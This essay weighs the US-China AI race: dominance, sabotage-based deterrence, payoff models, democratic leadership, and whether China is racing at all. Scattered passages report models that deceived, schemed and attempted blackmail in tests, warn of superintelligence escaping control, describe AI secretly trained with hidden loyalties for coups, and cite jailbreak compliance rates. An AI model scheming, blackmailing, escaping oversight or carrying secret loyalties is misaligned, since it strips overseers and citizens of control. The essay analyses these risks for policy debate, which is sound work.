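Breaking codes could give a country the sort of hidden advantage that people who worry about dominance have in mind. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and they are keeping the methods and the names of the algorithms secret. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was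 new and valid. A government that knew of such weaknesses before anyone else might be able to read its rivals' messages without their noticing.

The details make lasting dominance look less likely. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third with a similar model could probably do so too. Other labs all learned from the announcement that there was something to find, much as they did from the release of o1. The companies say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, aren't affected. Other countries can adopt those standards too. So a government that knew about the weaknesses first might have a year or two of unusually good intelligence about any rival that was slow to switch. That could matter a lot in a crisis, but its rivals could end the advantage by changing their software.

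### Whether the winner would be in control

A country could build a militarily decisive AI and still not dominate anyone if it couldn't control the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the risk is greater if superintelligence would be decisive, because an AI that could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power could also overwhelm those of the country that built it.

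To be decisive, the AI would also have to be far better than every other AI in the world, which probably means it improved extremely fast. Researchers would then have little time to check whether methods that kept one model under control still worked on the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about AI that does its own research. Such rapid progress is the most plausible way to turn a short lead into dominance, but it also makes it less likely that any group of people will still be in charge.

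If the people who built the AI did keep control of it, there might be very few of them. Katzke and Futerman observe that a company, a project leader or a handful of security officials with a decisive advantage over China would also have one over other Americans, and could carry out a coup much more easily. An American project's victory therefore wouldn't be enough for most Americans. They would also need a way to hold the winners to account, which would be hard to develop within a project that had to be fast and secret.

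### Whether rivals would wait

Katzke and Futerman think a government that seeks dominance through superintelligence faces a dilemma. If its rivals can spy on the project, they can steal the results and keep up, but if they can't spy on it, they may attack it, since an enemy about to gain a decisive advantage threatens their survival. They could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories instead of starting a nuclear war, and hope that the other side would rather accept the loss than escalate.

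A country could escape the dilemma if its rivals didn't realise how much was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals expected to win. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any of these would help. A rival that didn't realise what was at stake wouldn't be racing to build superintelligence, so there would be no race to win. The project would be hard to hide because it would use so much electricity and so many chips. If China expected to win, the race would have to be very close, which would leave the United States no spare time to make its AI safe.

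This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race out of fear that a rival is about to become dominant. It is weaker against someone who thinks Chinese leaders don't take superintelligence seriously yet but will in a few years, because that person could want to finish before they do. The rival's confidence also matters. A government that thought there was a 5% chance of an American superweapon would be unlikely to bomb Virginia, but it would spy and might build more missiles.

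In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals would expect them to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles. Since each state could do this to the others, none would try. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could retaliate. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

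If they are right, no country could count on becoming dominant by being ahead, because a project that came close would attract sabotage. But nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is obvious, and it is much harder to tell when someone is about to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training a decisive AI in a particular data centre, and fires missiles at it. They also expect AI to make data centres better at resisting cyberattacks, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. And as algorithms and chips improve, a country may eventually be able to build the same AI without the huge data centres that make good targets. They conclude that deterrence might delay progress but probably couldn't stop it permanently.

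Katzke and Futerman would prefer an agreement. In their model, each country gets 10 if both hold back from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects its rival to do. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

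That conclusion depends on giving a country that races alone a payoff of only 2, which makes winning nearly as bad as losing. After questioning whether dominance is likely, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise that payoff to 3. A country also gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races.

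Their case for restraint therefore has to rest on another of their arguments, that a country can make its rival less likely to race by not racing itself. If there is a 20% chance that China holds back when the United States races, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 to the United States. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that China responds by holding back too, so it is better only if American restraint raises that chance from 20% to more than about 47%.

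Inspections could help by letting each side see what the other was doing. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead. If an agreement with reliable inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the same government would hold back. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That seems less true now that the companies with the strongest models also sell AI to millions of customers.

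### If dominance is possible but unlikely

Even if all these doubts are justified, a 2% chance of permanent subjection is worth a great deal of effort to avoid, but small chances of other disasters matter too. Suppose that by hurrying, the United States could lower the chance of Chinese dominance from 3% to 1%, but would raise the chance of a major war or an uncontrolled superintelligence by 3 percentage points. If these outcomes are about equally bad, hurrying makes Americans less safe. These numbers are invented, and different ones could support the opposite conclusion, so the decision depends on how much hurrying changes each risk as well as on how bad each outcome would be.

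The fear of being dominated is also a reason to stay close behind the leader, which is easier than leading and would protect a country almost as well. If an eight-month lead isn't enough for the United States to dominate China, the same lead wouldn't be enough for China to dominate the United States.

How far behind a country can safely be depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every four months, a year's lag is a factor of eight, which might be safe. If it doubles every month, the same lag is a factor of about 4,000. Governments therefore have good reason to want to know how much AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies, and the evidence that Anthropic redacted is the kind they would need.

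Most countries have no prospect of being a close second. Brazil and Kenya can't protect themselves by keeping up, and they wouldn't gain much security if one great power pulled far ahead of the other. They are better off if nobody becomes dominant, whether because the leaders stay close together, inspections work, or AI turns out to be less decisive than Aschenbrenner expected.

Some precautions make sense whoever is ahead. A government can keep its nuclear command systems off any network that an AI could reach, help companies guard their models against theft, and replace weak encryption before someone exploits it. If the American government did all this, it would make Chinese dominance less likely without improving any American model. China's government could do the same to make American dominance less likely.

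## Whether democracies should lead

People who doubt that any country could dominate the world with AI may still care which country has the most advanced AI. A lead too small for conquest could still help a government spy on its own people or bully its neighbours. Many people think democracies should lead because their governments are less likely to do these things.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

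The most developed recent version of this argument is Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028*, which describes two ways the competition with China could turn out.

In the first scenario, the American government has cut off China's access to smuggled chips, offshore data centres and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't get a capability that American companies reach in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and democracies have time to set rules for it. In the second scenario, the American government does little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates for that gap by adopting its models faster. Its hackers get further into other countries' infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world.

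Anthropic's main fear is automated repression. Rulers have always needed people to watch and arrest their opponents, which has limited how much they could repress. AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, in western China, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also expects AI to change the military balance, and reports that China's armed forces use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

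Anthropic gains from controls on its Chinese rivals and also sells to the American military. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that some critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract.

Although the introduction to Anthropic's paper mentions China overtaking the United States, the detailed second scenario has Chinese models still a few months behind, roughly where they are now. So the paper mostly compares a large American lead with a small one. Someone could agree that a Chinese lead would be terrible and still doubt that an American lead of 18 months is much better than one of six months.

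Ding makes a related complaint in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). He thinks Anthropic offers a false choice between American leadership and worldwide authoritarian AI. He also objects to its claim that a government can field a new model's military capabilities within weeks, a claim that relies on a discussion of the war in Ukraine. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. China is also often slow to adopt technology, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

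Ding's evidence is stronger for armies and businesses than for surveillance. China's security services already have the cameras, databases and staff, so they could soon put a better model to use.

### The entente

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed much of this strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He called it an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting the same resources. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer to share the benefits with any country that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

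He saw no strong reason to expect AI to naturally favour democracy, and worried that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He argued that democracies would have to win the advantage and then use it well.

The later version has clearer terms. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a coalition whose members would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, defend each other, and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies but admit any country that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

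This offer is least attractive to the governments that worry Amodei most. A government that doesn't rely on mass surveillance could get chips and new medicines while giving up little, but a ruler who needs surveillance to stay in power would lose his protection, and faster drug approvals would hardly make up for that. The coalition would therefore have to rely on pressure to get such rulers to agree. Amodei recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China, and that it didn't.

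### Any state that answers to its citizens

The argument is easier to judge without the names of countries. A government answers to its citizens if they can vote it out, courts can overrule it and journalists can expose what it does. With "a state whose government answers to its citizens" in place of "America", the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI will gain great power over people at home and abroad.
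2. A government that answers to its citizens is less likely to abuse that power than one that doesn't.
3. If no state with such a government leads, a state without one will.
4. Therefore, a state whose government answers to its citizens should lead.

The argument that democracies should lead in AI is based on type of government, so it supports a Japanese or Canadian lead as strongly as an American one. It would also support a Chinese lead if China became a democracy and the United States stopped being one. An American who would object to a Canadian lead needs another reason, such as partiality toward their own country.

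Public arguments for an American lead often mix the goal of democratic leadership with that of national advantage. In December 2025, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that it matters enormously whether AI reflects democratic or authoritarian values (*Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He also said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, and recommended ways to extend "American dominance". Both goals support an American lead over China, but they might conflict if the United States were deciding whether to let a French company buy enough chips to catch up.

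The argument also holds only while the leading state stays democratic. In January 2026, Amodei noted in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some safeguards against governments turning their armed forces on their own people were already eroding in some democracies. A state whose courts weaken still has its chips and data centres, and whoever wins the next election inherits them. Anyone who supports a lead for democratic reasons should therefore want strong safeguards in place before the lead grows.

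Elections alone may not be enough, since a government could use AI to make sure it wins the next one. In the later essay, Amodei wants the most powerful nations to be democracies, "or at least" wants strong protections against AI-driven repression. The argument seems to depend more on the second condition.

Finally, the argument supports a coalition at least as well as a single nation. American AI already depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If those countries had a recognised say in how the coalition used its AI, they could withhold equipment from a member whose government stopped answering to its citizens. A country that led alone would face no such check. But a coalition would make decisions more slowly, and a rival would have more places to steal a model from.

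The obvious reply is that this is rather theoretical. Anthropic points out that China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories pursuing frontier AI. No other democracy, such as Japan or Canada, is in a position to lead, so in practice someone who accepts the premises has to back the United States.

That is true for now, but the reason for backing the United States still affects what it should do. If it leads on behalf of accountable governments, its allies have a claim to its best models and to a say in the rules, and it has no reason to hold back a French company that catches up. Its supporters can also withdraw their support if it stops leading on those governments' behalf. These conclusions don't follow if people support American leadership for its own sake.

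### Whether a lead would prevent repression

The first premise covers power at home and power abroad. A lead matters much less for power at home, because a government can watch its own citizens with AI that is good enough, even if it isn't the world's best.

Suppose American companies build a model in January 2028 that can read a whole country's messages and pick out everyone who dislikes the government. If China is six months behind, its government has a similar model in July 2028. With the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants, China's government gets one between January 2029 and January 2030. People in Xinjiang have six to 18 more months before the model arrives.

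Amodei writes that even if no power can overcome the others, the world could split into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government repressing its own population. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China.

The extra months are worth something if democracies use them. Amodei suggests building an international taboo against some uses of powerful AI for surveillance and propaganda, and treating them as crimes against humanity. In 2024 he also hoped democracies could offer information and AI services that autocracies couldn't block. A technical lead would be useful for that, though China's government has long experience blocking foreign services.

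Chip controls might do more than delay repression. Reading billions of conversations takes a lot of computing power, so a government with fewer chips can read fewer of them, however good its models are. But this is an argument for withholding chips from the security services, and it would apply even if Chinese and American models were equally good. The argument is also limited, because the facial recognition already in use in Xinjiang evidently runs on chips that China can get.

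The same goes for the conduct of American companies. Drexel (2026) observes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that these companies have been indispensable in building China's system of surveillance and control. Congress could forbid such help even if American models did not improve.

### Where AI is built and whose values it serves

Anthropic expects the political system where the most advanced AI is built to shape the technology's rules and norms everywhere. Existing models provide some evidence for this. Drexel notes that Chinese regulations require AI to "uphold core socialist values". GovCon Exec reports that when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025, the DeepSeek models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points four times as often. A student who learns history from such a model could absorb the party's version without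 realising it.

But the developer of an open-weight model can't control what others do with it. ChinAI reports that Perplexity, an American AI search company, offered its customers a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers has much more influence, because it can change the model's answers or cut off a user at any time. The leading American models are mostly closed, so the link between a country and the values its AI serves may be stronger for American AI than for Chinese AI. Whether that reassures a user abroad depends on how much they trust the company and the government that regulates it.

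The history of the internet gives reason to doubt that a technology spreads its makers' politics. Drexel describes how American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, and China then built an elaborate censorship system on top of it. Ding makes a similar point about Chinese technology, quoting two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure makes governments more repressive if they haven't already embraced authoritarianism.

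Yoo and Mueller's point leaves out governments that want to repress their opponents but lack the means. A president who wants to track every opposition activist but can't becomes more dangerous when a supplier sells him a working system. Anthropic says Chinese exports have helped autocrats in this way. The outcome in such cases depends on who sells the system and under what rules, and a country with the best models could still sell to that president if its laws allowed it.

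Drexel shares the aim of spreading American values but thinks technical superiority is a poor way to do it. American AI may even erode those values, through deepfakes and political messages designed to manipulate particular voters. He wants a national commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. He adds that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and he thinks diplomacy contributed more than nuclear superiority to the victory over the Soviet Union.

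### Safety practice and control

Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed testing whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

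That difference is very large and unlikely to be an accident of method. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) also presents the results as a matter of national security, and one of the American models was Anthropic's own Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights itself, so the results would not reflect any extra filters on DeepSeek's service. But anyone can download the weights and run them without filters, so this was a fair test of what a criminal could do. The models are now old, but Anthropic reports that the pattern continued in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which an independent assessment in April 2026 found far less likely than American models to refuse requests about such weapons.

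The figure of 3 in 13 is harder to interpret, because a laboratory can run tests without publishing them. It is more informative when compared with the same figure for American companies, including the less careful ones.

Neither figure has much to do with elections. DeepSeek could train its models to refuse more requests, and China's government could require it to, without becoming any more democratic. American companies publish more partly because some states now require it. Amodei lists transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois, but those laws could be repealed. The figures are therefore a reason to prefer whichever country has the more careful companies at the time, and the case for preferring the United States weakens if Chinese companies improve.

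A harder problem is that the AI might not obey anyone. If a government loses control of its AI, it no longer matters much whether that government answers to its citizens. Bauschard notices that Amodei warns that AI in general could escape human control, but treats AI as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China.

Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leading country loses control of its AI. If it keeps control, there is a 10% chance that an accountable government badly misuses the AI and a 50% chance that an unaccountable one does. The total risk is then

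- accountable leader: 20% + 80% × 10% = 28%
- unaccountable leader: 20% + 80% × 50% = 60%

Having the accountable government lead cuts the risk by 32 percentage points. If the chance of losing control is 80% instead, the total risk is 82% with the accountable government leading and 90% without, a difference of only 8 points. Someone who is more worried about losing control therefore has less reason to care who leads, unless one country is much better at keeping control than the other.

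The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and that it is against American security interests. Amodei rejects the view that a loss of control is inevitable or even probable, but he accepts that it is a real risk. He says training AI is more like growing something than building it, and reports that models have deceived, schemed and attempted blackmail in tests. Whether a lead gives a country more time to solve these problems is a separate question.

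### Power inside the leading country

The second premise, that accountable governments are less likely to abuse AI, relies on checks that AI could weaken. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak documents or resign. These checks work because a government needs many people's cooperation.

Before writing about METR's findings, Davidson examined this danger with Finnveden and Hadshar in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They think a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. As they note in the summary, even dictators today rely on other people to keep them in power. An army or civil service made up of AI could remove that need.

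Forethought lists three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train an AI to serve their interests, in a way that is hard to detect, so that systems throughout the government would side with them in a crisis. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, so an American lead would strengthen some of the people who need watching.

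Amodei largely agrees. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the groups he fears might seize power with AI, in order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, which he finds "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

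Existing law may not be enough to enforce that limit. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record everything people say to each other in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out what most citizens think of the government.

In his later essay, he proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, stopping the government from buying bulk data that it could use to watch Americans, and giving anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies let several parties use their most advanced systems and check those systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI from more than one supplier.

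Most of these remedies would do little to weaken the United States in its competition with China. Banning armed drones from American streets, for example, doesn't slow down any laboratory. Sharing the most advanced systems is harder, because each extra group with access gives spies another opportunity. If a government asks its citizens to support a bigger lead but refuses even the remedies that barely affect competition, those citizens have reason to doubt that its purpose is to protect democracy.

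The United States and China still differ in that Americans can vote out their government, sue it and publish what it does, while people in China mostly can't. But the argument for democratic leadership holds only if those checks survive AI, and leading in AI doesn't by itself preserve them.

### Autocracy at home and aggression abroad

Some critics reject the moral contrast altogether. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs in reply to Amodei's January essay, argues that outsiders should ask whether a country is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. Amodei admits that Chinese people are the most likely victims of repression by their own government, but the article argues that this doesn't make China a threat to anyone else. It contrasts China's conduct abroad with that of the United States, which has fought wars from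 Vietnam to Iraq, overthrown foreign governments and seized Venezuela's president.

American voters can punish a president for harming Americans, but people in Iraq had no vote in American elections. So the second premise is much better supported for power at home than for power abroad, where the government doesn't answer to the people it affects.

The magazine's comparison is less convincing as a forecast. The United States has been the strongest country in the world for decades, and its record partly reflects what a country does when nobody can stop it. China has had fewer chances to act that way. It also claims self-governing Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. An autocratic government with a large AI lead might behave better abroad than the United States has, but if it didn't, its citizens would have no way to stop it.

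Current Affairs raises a further objection, the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look like a threat to another. Amodei's coalition would be especially prone to this because he wants it to help democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who reads that has good reason to think the coalition wants to change China's government as well as defend democracies from it.

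### China's stated principles

China's government presents its own approach as fairer. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back, and calls for respect for national sovereignty and a bigger voice for developing countries.

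*Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) examines Chinese and American policy documents from 2016 to 2025. Fang and Zhang, who teach at universities in Beijing, write that China presents AI as part of economic development and offers other countries mutual benefit. China also tries to get its technical standards adopted along with the infrastructure it provides. Its Digital Silk Road, launched in 2015, has included more than 130 projects, among them data centres and smart cities in Kenya. They write that the United States relies more on innovation, ethical principles and cooperation with allies, while shutting out competitors.

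The Chinese principles deserve the same test as the American ones. An equal right to develop AI would benefit Brazil or Kenya, and export controls conflict with it. But the right belongs to states. A principle that protects every social system from outside interference also protects a government that uses AI against its own people, so it does not help someone under surveillance in Xinjiang.

A country that opposes holding others back should not do so itself when it has the advantage. Chhabra complains that Beijing makes the United States and its allies apply for licences to buy rare earths and magnets, which many industries need. China can say that it is only responding to American restrictions, a claim either side can usually make. But China's principles would be easier to believe if it followed them where it leads.

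### Countries that would follow

Fang and Zhang argue that being ahead in a technology is different from leading other countries. Usain Bolt was the world's fastest sprinter, but his competitors didn't regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe, another Olympic champion, became a leader in athletics when he ran its governing body and changed the sport's rules. By this standard, a country leads in AI only if others accept its norms, and it isn't enough that they buy its products. Fang and Zhang don't consider the European Union a leader, because few other countries follow its strict AI rules.

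Even if American models are the best, democratic values may not spread with them, because other governments will weigh what they need, what the models cost and whom they trust. Fang and Zhang find that the United States mostly attracts democratic allies, while China attracts developing countries that want infrastructure. Some governments deal with both so that neither can cut them off or spy on everything they do.

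For many countries, continued competition may be better than having either side win. When President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, Drexel writes, the Soviet Union had to compete by building reactors for other countries at high cost to itself. Kenya can bargain in a similar way today if an American company and Huawei want the same contract. In Anthropic's first scenario, Kenya would lose much of that bargaining power because Chinese companies would sell to few countries outside a narrow group of autocracies.

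Other countries have more to fear from China than from a lack of suppliers. Taiwan has strong reasons to want the United States, its main protector, to lead in AI. A democracy activist in a country that buys Chinese surveillance systems may want American companies to win the next contract, if those companies would refuse to supply the same tools. The nurse in Nairobi may prefer that the strongest AI belong to a country with free elections and a free press, where journalists can at least report what its government does to Kenyans, but she cannot vote in that country.

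A coalition could give her government some of what a vote would have given her. It could promise not to cut off hospitals during a trade dispute, let Kenyan officials see safety test results, and give members a say in the rules. Amodei's plan already includes shared benefits and common safety standards, and leaves each member in charge of its own affairs. The plan is also meant to make staying outside less and less attractive. A country that joined mainly to avoid that pressure would have much less reason to stay if China offered it better terms.

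## Whether China is running the same race

Most arguments for staying ahead of China assume that China has the same goal and is trying to reach it first. Aschenbrenner's warning about a Chinese superintelligence makes sense only if somebody in China is trying to build one. People who object to slowing down because China would carry on anyway are making a second assumption, about how China would respond. Competition can be fierce even if both assumptions are false. A government might want cheap AI in every factory and care little about superintelligence, or it might want superintelligence but be willing to wait if the United States waited too.

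It helps to consider the Chinese state, companies and armed forces separately, because people often cite evidence about one as if it settled the question for all three.

### What the state has asked for

The best evidence that the state is racing is still the 2017 plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030. Later documents suggest other priorities. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, AI Plus, the most comprehensive plan for China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about using AI throughout the economy, most urgently to boost growth and cope with demographic problems. The March 2026 five-year plan mentions general AI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. Even that may mean less than it seems, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

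Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee much the same thing in April in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He said that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and public services, and they particularly emphasize robots, where China's factories give it an advantage.

The plans are instructions to ministries and provinces, so an omission from them is more informative than an omission from a speech. But a government wouldn't announce a secret project in a five-year plan, just as Roosevelt's published budgets didn't mention the Manhattan Project.

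Even a secret state-led attempt at superintelligence would need chips, and China has so few advanced ones that the state would almost have to pool them. Pooling them would be harder to hide than the intention behind it, and Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. But this is evidence only against a project run by the state. Chinese companies could still be racing each other, as American companies plainly are without Washington having pooled their compute.

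Chan does compare one Chinese effort, the drive to make advanced chips without foreign help, to the Manhattan Project. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, especially in semiconductors. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Hospitals and car factories need chips too, so the drive is compatible with everything in AI Plus. It would also give China's leaders the means to race for superintelligence later if they changed their minds.

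### What the companies are building

Some Chinese companies say they have the same goal as American ones. DeepSeek's leaders say they want AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence with AGI as an intermediate stage.

Chinese companies have much smaller AI budgets than American ones. Chan puts Alibaba's planned investment in AI at over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, and the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Opinion in China about how to reach AGI is also more varied. Several prominent scientists there think AGI will require a body that can act in the physical world, so they doubt that ever larger language models will be enough.

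Despite those budgets, Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have stayed within months of the frontier in 2026. For someone worried about what a Chinese model could do to a power grid, that small gap matters more than the wording of AI Plus.

A company can stay close to the leader without trying to be first. Following is cheaper, since a follower knows which ideas work and can train on the leader's answers, a practice called distillation. But Chan thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese labs' progress, and he credits them with real innovations of their own. A shortage of chips, more than a lack of ambition, may be keeping them in second place. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies, a description that fit better in 2025 than it does now.

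Beijing could rein in these companies if it disliked their direction, as it did with Jack Ma's, or it could adopt their goal as its own. So we can't infer what the state wants from the companies' ambitions, but those ambitions do shorten the time it would need to join a race.

### What the armed forces want

The case for a military contest is much stronger. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications along with government and think tank papers. According to this literature, the People's Liberation Army is moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military experts treat AI-enabled combat as a focal point of competition between major powers. The Pentagon has similar aims, and its 2023 strategy for adopting AI refers to "decisive superiority on the battlefield".

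A general who wants drones that can coordinate themselves doesn't need superintelligence, and may be satisfied with a model several months behind the best. China's plans for military AI give the United States and Taiwan good reason to improve their defences, but they aren't much evidence that China's generals are trying to build AGI before anyone else.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States hasn't consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

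That seems right for the state, as long as the "yet" is kept. Beijing would probably have to pool chips and close off its laboratories before making a serious attempt, and outsiders might notice. Reuters reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which is at least one small sign of this kind.

### Where the story of a race came from

Many people in Washington take the race for granted, even though the evidence about the Chinese state is mixed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, uses the phrase "the most dangerous fiction" for the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this claim was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors".

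Transformer's article draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors, one of whom also wrote the article. They say American fears of losing began with the publication of the 2017 plan. That same year, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.

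In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025, during the debate over a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, the American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

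It is hard to tell how much difference this made. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, reports that opponents of SB 1047 also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments, and suggests that the China argument works best in national politics. Yet the ban on state laws was a national measure, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the premise that there is a race. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales because of it, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing technology with the world. OpenAI's advice to the White House on its 2025 AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* accepts that there is a race and argues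 that winning it requires federal safety standards, because Americans won't use AI they don't trust. So even someone who is sure that China is racing needs a further argument for weaker regulation.

The claim that China is racing may be true even if companies benefit from making it, but their interest makes their word weaker evidence. If OpenAI would have warned about China whether or not China was racing, its warning isn't evidence either way, and we have to go back to the Chinese plans, budgets and chips.

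The same caution applies to people who deny that there is a race. In April 2026 Xue Lan, who chairs China's expert committee on AI governance, told a panel in the US Capitol that the race was "an inaccurate narrative". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which is hostile to the event, points out that he also advises China's cabinet. His government would gain if Americans relaxed and sold it more chips. Critics of the race narrative have also sometimes relied on weak or dated evidence. For example, one figure that He and Heeks collect from them is a count of 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, but Stanford's 2026 index counted 50 and 30.

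Some of the people who describe an AI race with China clearly believe in it. President Biden's senior advisers told Axios on background that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting to AI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors accept that some people sincerely believe in the race and have legitimate concerns, but they worry mainly about what happens when governments act on that belief.

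### How fear can produce a race

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name "security dilemma" to a trap that can catch two states even if neither wants to attack the other. It works like this:

1. One state can't be sure what the other intends, so it takes a step to protect itself.
2. The other state can't be sure that the step is only protective, and it now has more to fear.
3. It takes a step of its own.
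4. The first state sees this as proof that it was right to worry, and does more.

Both end up poorer and less safe, though each move was reasonable given what its government knew.

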